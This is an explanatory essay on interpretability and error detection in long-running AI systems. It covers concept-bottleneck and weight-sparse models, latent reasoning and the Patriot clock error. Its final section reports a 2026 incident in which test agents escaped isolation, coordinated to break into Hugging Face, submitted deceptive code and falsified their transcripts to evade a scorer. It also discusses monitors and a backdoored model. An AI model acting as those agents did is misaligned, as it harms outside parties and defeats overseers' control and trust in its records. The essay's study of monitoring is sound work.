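No list of concepts covers everything people write about, so a strict bottleneck would badly damage a general language model. The company Guide Labs tried a looser bottleneck in Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights released in February 2026. The company claimed in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that the model was the first interpretable one that could trace any token to its input, to human concepts and to its training data.

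Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design. Just before the model scores the possible output tokens, an extra module splits its activation vector *h* into parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, *k̂*, is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, *û*, is a weighted sum of vectors for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without names, and ε is the remainder. The last step, which scores tokens, is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and from ε. This makes the step an additive model with concepts as its inputs.

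Guide Labs reports that concepts, including the unnamed ones, account for 87.6% of the size of these contributions. For example, if the word "thermostat" got 1.2 points from named concepts, 1.4 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the remainder, the concepts' share would be about 87%, but named concepts would account for only 40% of the score.

The split is also exact by definition, since ε is whatever the other parts miss, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were useless. To discourage the model from relying on ε, the team randomly removed parts of it during training. They considered leaving ε out altogether but found that this weakened the model too much. They don't claim that people can understand the rest of the model. An operator could see that "Fahrenheit" contributed little to an answer, but not why the layers underneath gave it a low score.

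On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, trained with roughly two to sixteen times as much compute as Steerling, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Because of this difference in compute, the comparison can't show how much the concept module lowered Steerling's score. In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module on the same data and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. All of these figures come from the developer.

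A commenter in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* objected that training activations to match labels might make a model look interpretable even though the labelled concepts don't drive its decisions. The exact split partly addresses this objection, because each concept adds to the scores. But leakage is still possible, since a concept named "sports" could also carry information about gender.

A better test is to change a concept and see how the model's output changes. At first, some of the rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Further training raised the model's score from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, on a measure that combines expressing the chosen concept with writing fluently. Before that training, the model scored 1.16 when the researchers put the concept in the prompt instead.

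Correcting a language model's mistakes is harder than changing what it writes about. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested several methods on Steerling and on an ordinary language model, one of which replaced Steerling's concept scores with chosen values. It concludes that such methods can't correct language models' errors, even with near-perfect internal representations. The building manager's simple fix may not work on a model of this size.

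### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

Another approach leaves the concepts unnamed and makes the connections between neurons few enough to trace. In an ordinary network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

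They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform the task with everything outside it frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

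The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another records whether it was single or double. An attention component later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing only the circuit's few parts badly impaired the model, which showed the researchers that the circuit was necessary.

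Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It roughly averages the number of opening brackets over all tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. With made-up numbers, a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 20 tokens the nested list also gives 0.1, and the model will close it with only one bracket.

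Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed it on the full model. They could also cause the opposite error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the first error. The confirmed prediction is strong evidence that readable internals can reveal an error before anyone has seen it in use.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. The researchers have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each, and some parts of the circuits still had several functions.

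A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. OpenAI's team has also tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model produces a matching change in the ordinary one. This worked on two simple tasks, better on one than on the other.

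### Agents as grey boxes

An agent can become easier to inspect even if the language models inside it stay opaque. Suppose a developer rebuilds the office agent from separate components. A language model reads each sensor's documents and sends a typed message, which has fixed fields and allows only certain kinds of values:

- sensor: 7
- value: 68
- unit: Fahrenheit
- source: installation manual

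Ordinary code checks the message and stores it in a database outside the model's context window. More code converts and averages the readings, and a second language model writes the report. A separate plan file lists the twelve sensors to read and the order of the steps.

The whole agent is now a grey box by comprehension. The operator can understand the plan, the messages, the database and the code, but not how the models produce their messages. Some errors become easy to catch, while others stay inside a component:

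| Error | Can the operator see it from outside the models? |
|---|---|
| A summary drops the note that sensor 7 uses Fahrenheit | Yes, the database still has the unit |
| The reading model leaves out the unit | Yes, the software rejects the message |
| The agent skips a sensor | Yes, the plan lists twelve and the database has eleven |
| The reading model labels 68 as Celsius | Only if another check rejects 68 °C as implausible |
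| The reading model copies 21 as 20 | Not without going back to the source |
| The planning model overlooks a thirteenth sensor | No, the readings match the plan |

This design generally exposes missing, inconsistent and forbidden values and shows which component produced them, but it doesn't reveal a wrong value that is allowed and plausible. The operator can correct a field and rerun everything after it, much as the manager corrected a concept.

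Messages can also leak information. A field that accepts only "Celsius" or "Fahrenheit" carries at most one bit. If the developer adds a 100-token field for notes, it can carry up to about 1,560 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the software can't easily check what the notes mean. But without that field, the model can't report an unexpected problem, such as a sensor in direct sunlight.

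A model can also write one plan and follow another, so the plan is only as reliable as the record of what the agent did. The software that runs the tools should keep that record, and the operator should compare it with the plan.

Some researchers are instead working on systems whose intermediate states are harder to read. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) deals with agents that pass activation vectors to one another instead of text. An operator could record every message in such a system without being able to read any of them.

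### Reasoning in vectors

A single model can also reason in vectors. Instead of picking a token after each pass, a model with latent reasoning feeds its last activation vector back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

$$h_t = F\big(E(x), e_{1:t}\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

*E*(*x*) stands for the prompt's vectors, *F* is the network, and *hₜ* is its final vector at step *t*. The function *g* either adjusts that vector or leaves it unchanged, and the result becomes the next input. After a set number of steps, the model goes back to writing text.

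One such model, Coconut, starts with written reasoning and replaces more of it with vectors as training goes on. Another, CODI, learns to compress its own written reasoning into vectors. A related design, recurrent depth, runs the same group of layers several times before producing a token. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that extra passes improve results on some reasoning tests without needing new weights for each pass. However, *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) notes that too many passes can make predictions worse.

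Researchers want models that reason in vectors instead of text partly because each token carries little information. Choosing one token from 50,000 conveys at most 15.6 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits, although a model won't use all of them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites this loss of information as an incentive to move away from text. A few vectors may also replace a long passage of reasoning, which saves time.

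A vector can also represent several possibilities at once. Suppose a model is looking for a route from A, and both B and C are one step away. In text it would normally have to name one first, but a vector can contain a mixture of the two, and the next step can explore from both. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* describes theoretical work showing that this is possible for a simple kind of route-finding problem. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) adds that the same method can work with images and other data besides text.

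The 80-layer model from earlier could finish a 200-step calculation without writing any text by feeding its vector back in, so the operator loses the text that long calculations used to require. Someone with the weights could still recompute the vectors later, but only in order, because each depends on the one before. Small rounding differences could also build up.

Monitoring may still be possible when a model reasons in vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment on a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor, in which probes on the vectors detected misaligned reasoning even when the final answer looked fine.

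## Why opacity makes errors harder to detect in systems that run for a long time

The model with the planted backdoor had a problem inside it while its answers still looked fine. Engineers who build dependable computers call the cause of such a problem a fault, the wrong internal state an error, and the visible result a failure. These distinctions matter most in systems that run for days or months.

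### Faults, errors and failures

In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined the terms roughly as follows:

- **Failure:** the service a system delivers departs from correct service.
- **Error:** part of the system's state is wrong in a way that may lead to a failure.
- **Fault:** whatever people judge to be the cause of the error.

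When the office agent reports 24 °C, the fault is the compaction of its context, which dropped the note that the reading of 68 was in Fahrenheit. The error is the unlabelled 68 left in the context, and then the mean of 24 °C calculated from it. The failure occurs when the incorrect report reaches the building manager.

A fault can stay dormant, as the same compaction would in a building where every sensor reports in Celsius. An error can disappear without causing a failure if the system overwrites the wrong value or never needs it. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent if it is present but undetected, and they stress that many errors never reach the output.

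One component's failure is a fault for the next. If the agent sends its report to a heating controller, the controller receives the wrong mean of 24 as input and may switch off the heating in a cold office. Whether the 24 counts as an error or a failure therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

A check on outputs can detect an error only after it causes a failure. The detection delay is the time from the start of the error to the first failure, plus the time it takes someone to notice that failure. Better output tests shorten only the second part.

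### Seventeen steps of warning

In a made-up example, a hidden quantity, such as a backlog of unprocessed messages, starts at 1, grows by 10% per step, and affects the output only when it exceeds 10. After *n* steps it is 1.1ⁿ, which is 9.85 at step 24 and 10.83 at step 25. An operator who tests the output at every step will see 24 passes in a row before the first failure.

If she has a sensor on the quantity itself, with an alarm at 2, it goes off at step 8, when the value is 2.14. That gives her 17 more steps in which to act. In general, if the quantity grows by a fraction *g* per step, the sensor gives a warning of about

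$$\frac{\ln(\text{output threshold} / \text{sensor threshold})}{\ln(1+g)}$$

steps. At 1% growth, the sensor goes off at step 70 and the output fails at step 232, so the warning lasts 162 steps. Slow errors are the ones for which a look inside helps most. They are also the ones that a short test misses, since a system with 1% growth would pass a test of 200 steps.

The sensor does well in this example partly because someone knew which quantity to measure and the quantity rose smoothly. If the quantity had jumped from 1 to 12 in a single step, the sensor and the output test would have gone off at the same time. A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm, but also more false alarms if the quantity normally fluctuates.

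### How mistakes accumulate

A long run also gives new errors more chances to start. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a run of n steps has no errors is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation around to find how long a task a model can complete. If *p* is the accuracy per step and *s* is the chance of getting through the whole task, the length is

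$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A system that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show up in a short test, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required almost no reasoning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models did the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half its runs.

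Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models were still nearly perfect. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did, and making them bigger did not help. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text the way it has been going, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

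Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. However, this does not correct the earlier errors. The experiment counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its current total, even if that total was already wrong. If the total is off by 12, it is still off by 12 after the model correctly adds 7.

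Having the model write down its state may help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which uses the same family of models, reports that the models kept a counter correctly when they wrote it out. Another team's agents had to track the round number implicitly over 196 interdependent tool calls, and they lost track of it.

Current models get much further, but they still fail at long tasks more often than short ones. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, built 105 tasks that an agent carries out at a computer's command line. They measure a task by its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. Many existing tasks were shallow. Of the artificially generated ones that a model solved, 94% needed no more than three turns.

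Huang and colleagues split their own tasks into segments, each dependent on changes made in the previous one, and stopped a run at the first segment the agent failed. All six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed fewer than half the tasks. This is partly because a model had to pass every segment to pass a task. A model that passed 88% of segments would pass six in a row only 46% of the time.

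Other recent tests also show that longer runs fail more often. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 of 77 long tasks, and several weaker models made a lot of progress on tasks they did not finish. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On 13-step sequences, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short ones, though its score fell far less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding software. Neither test shows that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because a longer task can also be harder at each step.

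### What carries an error forward

An error can last only as long as something stores it. Long-running AI systems have several kinds of storage, and the office agent's lost note could end up in any of them:

| What persists | How the error gets in | Can a person read it? | Does a restart remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The agent writes a mean of 24 and reads it again at the next step | Yes | Yes |
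| Summaries | A compaction leaves out that sensor 7 uses Fahrenheit | Yes, but the omission leaves no trace in the summary | Only if the agent starts again from the sources |
| Stored notes | The agent saves "all sensors report in Celsius" for later jobs | Yes | No |
| Changed files | The agent overwrites a correct table of temperatures | Yes, and a backup would show the change | No |
| Updated weights | The developer trains the next version on the agent's transcripts | No, only as unlabelled numbers | No, someone has to go back to older weights |

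The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how agents reuse flawed intermediate results in later decisions. It also warns that asking an agent to review its own work repeatedly may entrench an early bias. This could happen to the office agent, because it would check its report against the same incomplete summary it wrote the report from.

Most of this storage is text. A person can find a false sentence in a file of notes without interpreting a neural network, though they have to read the file and know that the sentence is false. The exception is model weights, which nobody can read. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on other models' runs, using only the segments that had passed their automatic checks. This is a sensible precaution, but any mistake the checks missed would go into the training data and then into the small model's weights.

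In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured the errors 19 models made in editing jobs that can be undone. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it does both jobs perfectly, the result matches the original. The researchers chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields of work.

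Each edit took place in a fresh session, so the models had no history of their own mistakes to imitate. Errors passed from one edit to the next only through the document.

| Model | Match with the original after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |

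GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 looked equally good after two edits, so a test that short would have given a buyer no reason to prefer either. The damage also varied by subject, and 17 of the 19 models could edit Python code without loss.

Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total loss in score came from a few round trips that each lowered it by at least ten points. The models got through some others almost perfectly. The best models mostly garbled content but left it in place, while weaker ones tended to delete it. Someone counting the ledger's entries would notice a deletion, but not a payment of 200 that had become 800.

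These were leading models in the spring of 2026, and newer ones probably do better. The pattern still matters for inspection because, unlike the slowly growing quantity, an error that appears all at once has no early stage for a sensor inside the model to detect. Yet it can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody opens that part of the file.

### Missing ground truth and slow drift

Laban and colleagues could measure the damage because they knew what the document should look like, which operators of real systems often don't know. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected accounts of such difficulties for NIST from 87 papers and three workshops with people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They took no measurements of their own.

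Participants lacked, among other things, ground truth, meaning data known to be correct. In live use the right answers often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. The building manager can check the office agent with a hand-held thermometer. But a company whose agent summarises 1,000 complaints a week would have to read the complaints itself, which is the work it wanted to avoid, to know whether the summaries are right.

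Even without correct answers to compare against, an operator can still look for drift, a change over time in the data or in how well the system works. This requires a baseline, which is hard to choose. For example, an ageing room temperature sensor might read another 0.1 °C too high each week. An alarm that compares each week with the week before, and is set to go off at a difference of 0.5 °C, will never detect this, and after a year the sensor will read 5.2 °C too high. An alarm that always compares with the first week will catch the fault within two months, but it will also go off every spring, when the rooms actually get warmer.

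Some problems show up only in records that cover a long period, and Rao and colleagues list the effort of keeping such records as a barrier. Workshop participants wanted guidance on where to set baselines and how far a system may depart from them before someone steps in. One asked how to detect "when a model becomes stale".

### The argument in steps

The case that opacity makes long runs riskier has four premises and a conclusion:

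1. A system can contain an error for a long time before the error causes a failure.
2. Someone who sees only the outputs can't detect the error until then.
3. The longer a system runs, the more errors it is likely to contain, and the further they can spread.
4. Someone who can read and interpret the internal state can detect some of these errors earlier.
5. Opacity therefore makes errors harder to detect in systems that run for a long time.

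Errors can stay silent for a time, as the growth example and the corrupted ledgers show. But many latent errors never do any harm, so an operator who stopped the system for each one would stop it far too often.

The outputs of a sealed box reveal nothing before the first failure, but whoever runs an agent can read its files, notes and tool calls long before the final report. Only the computation between one token and the next stays hidden. When an agent works in many small, recorded steps, much less is hidden than in a sealed box. More is hidden when a model does a lot of work without writing, and still more is hidden from a customer who gets only the report.

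Errors usually build up over time, but they don't have to. Agents detect and fix some of their own mistakes. Whether errors build up depends largely on how much the system carries over from one step to the next. A thermostat that takes a fresh reading every minute is no more likely to be wrong after a year than after a day, unless its parts wear out.

The weakest premise is that inspecting a system's internals reveals errors earlier. This holds only if the internal state differs from a normal one and someone can recognise the difference. Probes that predict when an agent should have called a tool are one attempt to detect such differences. After the compaction, however, the office agent's activations may contain no sign of trouble, because the model computed the mean correctly from the text it had. An engineer might therefore learn more from the installation manual than from understanding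 every neuron.

The conclusion holds for errors that leave a recognisable mark inside the system before they show up in its outputs, files or logs. Nobody can yet estimate well how many errors in today's agents are like that, because most of the internals remain unlabelled.

### Catching errors without looking inside

Many reliable systems use checks that don't require seeing inside the system. An end-to-end check compares the final result with what it should be. Reconciliation compares two separately kept records, such as a company's books and its bank statement. A restart discards the accumulated state.

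Such checks can be very effective, even though they don't inspect the model's activations. With a 1% error rate per step, an agent has only a 5% chance of finishing 300 steps without a mistake. If it saves its state every ten steps, and a perfect check decides whether to accept the latest ten or repeat them, about 90% of these blocks will pass on the first attempt. The agent will always finish correctly, and it will need about 332 steps on average, 11% more than without the checks.

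Much depends on how good the check is. If it catches only 80% of the bad blocks, the chance of an error-free run falls to about 53%. Laban and colleagues found that general-purpose comparisons, including one in which GPT-5.4 judged how similar two documents were, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the damage. The researchers had to write a separate comparison for each of the 52 fields. The one for recipes, for example, ignores the order of the ingredients but detects a change in the amount of butter.

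A check can also miss an error no matter how many times it is repeated. One of the ledger tasks is to convert the amounts to euros and back. A model that used the same wrong exchange rate in both directions would return a ledger that matched the original, even though every figure in the euro version was wrong.

The checks that Huang and colleagues used query the running software, for example by testing whether a client gets an answer from a server, and the checks at the end of a task retest the earlier results. The agent that wrote the checks also had instructions to ensure that at least one check in each segment would fail if the crucial step was missing. If every check still passes when someone has deliberately left the fault in, passing them doesn't show that the fault was fixed.

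Restarting a system is easy and clears its context, but any errors in what the system reloads come back. An agent that restarts from its own summary will still treat the readings from all twelve sensors as Celsius.

Outside checks are enough when there is an independent source of correct answers, the check covers everything that matters, and it runs before damage becomes permanent. An agent that enters invoices overnight meets these conditions if an accountant reconciles its entries with the orders each morning, before any money goes out. The conditions aren't met when an agent answers questions about medicines all day, because nobody has the correct answers ready and patients act on the replies at once.

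### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Errors can go unnoticed in readable systems too. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to the battery's software.

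When a Patriot's radar detected a possible missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and looked only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted in whole tenths of a second, so the software had to multiply by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the stored value was too small by about one part in a million.

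A millionth is very little, but the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds:

$$360{,}000 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

GAO calculated how far the range gate had moved by then:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

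After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the target fell outside the range gate, the area where the radar searched for an incoming missile. The battery at Dhahran had therefore been unable to track a Scud for more than three days, but the failure had no visible effect until a Scud arrived.

The computer scientist Robert Skeel saw a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the clock is slow by a millionth for both, the difference is wrong by only a millionth. For pulses one second apart, that is a harmless microsecond. Skeel reported in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the software was about 20 years old and that programmers had modified it to deal with fast missiles. They added a more accurate way to convert the time, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. Because of this partial fix, the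 computer subtracted a slightly wrong time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the whole 0.34 seconds went into the prediction.

The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data that showed the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, and the system loses its target at 50%, so a battery could run for at most 20 hours before it needed a restart, which would have set the clock back to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. According to GAO, officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

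The Israelis had their data because they attached recorders to their batteries. American commanders also had recorders, but left them off because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. A recorder, or a few lines of code comparing the two ways of converting the time, could have shown the clock error growing from the first hour.

The Patriot case shows that readable code is not enough to ensure that errors are detected. Anyone at the Patriot office could have read the relevant lines, but the error went undetected on the battery for days because nobody was measuring it there. The case also shows the benefits of readable code. The Army released corrected software five days after the Israeli data arrived, although it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO's investigators could read the machine instructions, find the cause and check the correction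 by doing the calculations themselves.

### What opacity adds

If the clock conversion had been part of a large neural network, the Army could still have seen from the Israeli data that the gate was shifting, but it would have had much more trouble finding out why. An engineer who knows that a clock error exists can put a sensor on the clock. In a network, she would first have to find where the activations represent time, if they do so anywhere in particular. Until she can decode the quantity that is going wrong, she has to wait for a failure, so the detection delay includes the whole silent period.

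Finding where an error began also takes longer when engineers can't read the system's state. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and a copy of the state is saved after each one. If an engineer can tell a good state from a bad one, she can check step 500, then step 250 or 750, and find the first bad step after about ten checks. If she can't read the state, she has to let the system run on from step 500 and see whether it fails. Language models choose tokens at random, so a single rerun is weak evidence. If a bad state leads to a failure in 30% of reruns and a good one in 10%, she will need dozens of reruns to tell them apart, and dozens more for each further step she tests.

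When an agent fails, it is hard to tell even broadly which part failed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists separating the model's failures from those of the software around it among the areas where the field most needs progress. A participant in the NIST workshops asked a similar question about harm in general, "is there some way to backtrack?"

Opacity also makes it harder to tell whether a repair worked. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults left in large, complex software are hard to reproduce, because they depend on rare combinations of input and internal state. If a failure used to occur in 1% of runs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean runs after a repair that did nothing. With readable code, an engineer can also inspect the repair itself. For example, she can list the half-dozen places where the Patriot software converted the time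 and check that each one now uses the accurate method. A developer who retrains a network has no such list, and the new weights may also have changed answers that nobody tested.

In the growth example, an operator who changes something and restarts the system will see 24 good outputs whether or not the change worked, but with the sensor she would know by step 8.

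## What investigators could see in recent AI incidents and audits

OpenAI had no working sensor of this kind on its agents in July 2026. The agents first reached the public internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first reached the internet.

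The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages.

Some people at OpenAI had seen part of this earlier, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the company's network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The messages were readable text, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not learn of their significance in time.

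### 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to prepare METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought.

For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample like that can show how an attack went, but not how many agents stayed out of it. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the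 board.

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 100 working years to finish them. The researchers therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, too much to check thoroughly by hand. One missed a large part of the data behind a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second one, which the researchers asked to review the case, suggested the first might have made it sound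 too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

Even so, the text answered a good many questions:

| Question | Main evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents work together? | The message board | Yes, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack |
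| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Chains of thought and messages | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers |
| Did they know it was off-limits? | Chains of thought | Yes, but they thought the results would be useful and wanted to help the other agents |
| Did impossible tasks contribute? | Which tasks came up on the board | Very probably, since 93% of them came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved |
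| Why did many agents stop at once early on 12 July? | The times at which transcripts end | Unknown, though an outside process probably stopped them |

The fourth answer is based on numbers in OpenAI's report and requires neither internals nor written reasoning. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and each of these was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task.

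### Partly falsified records

About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, in which the recorded command or its output was not the real one. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed at least one case that the researchers knew about. They couldn't rule out more skilful falsification, but thought that if it had happened, they would also have seen some moderately skilful attempts. That inference is reasonable if the agents' methods improved gradually.

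OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7%, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, or the two reports cover different attempts.

The agents falsified records because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. Investigators could learn about this belief because the agents wrote about it at length. The agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train on them. In this incident, the written reasoning was therefore a better guide to what an agent was doing than the record of its actions. A model like Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning, might not have left such a guide.

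The investigators still had to interpret the reasoning, and they marked some passages whose meaning they weren't sure of. They also had to rely on a search by language models to count motives. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

### Whether anyone read the internals

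Henry searched both reports for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. The investigators could have described a probe in other terms, but the evidence they say they used also suggests that they didn't inspect the models' internals. METR's main sources were the messages and transcripts, and its "classifiers" were language models reading text. OpenAI describes reviewing chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of runs.

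The investigators could not even send a prompt to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could presumably still decrypt the weights and recompute activations from the transcripts, except where text is missing.

For a model the size of the 70-billion-weight example, storing the residual stream for 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each would take about 5,000 terabytes. Storing only probe scores would take far less space, but someone would first have to find probes that worked on such long texts.

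Internal readings would have added little about the agents' main motive, which the agents stated openly. The readings might have helped explain the obscure passages, or why some agents took part without giving a reason. Being able to run the model would probably have helped more. An investigator could have restarted an agent from the point where it first thought about falsifying its record, told it that nobody would check, and seen whether it lost interest in the idea.

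The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Removing parts of the training data and retraining would be more thorough. These steps would all help explain an incident without requiring investigators to decode the models' activations.

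### The replay and the September alert

OpenAI claimed in its August report that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had by then would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In the later replay that Business Today reported, the expanded system gave more than 30 hours' warning.

A language model reading text most likely raised the alarm. The expanded system includes activation probes, but the August claim was only about the monitor that reads reasoning and actions. Running probes on the main model's transcripts would also have required the weights that OpenAI had locked away.

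The replay is good evidence that the text contained enough information for a monitor to recognise the problem early. But OpenAI ran it with hindsight, and recorded agents can't react to being watched.

Replaying one incident also doesn't show the monitor's false-alarm rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have had 200 false alarms from this evaluation alone. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams that receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With 200 such alerts, teams would either pause a lot of activity or make some decisions hastily.

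Nor can a replay show what people would have done. The June responders had an alert, found its source and let the run continue.

OpenAI ran a similar test on its "auto-review" feature, in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, the feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Because it checks commands before they run, it is more useful than an early alert if the first harmful action is irreversible.

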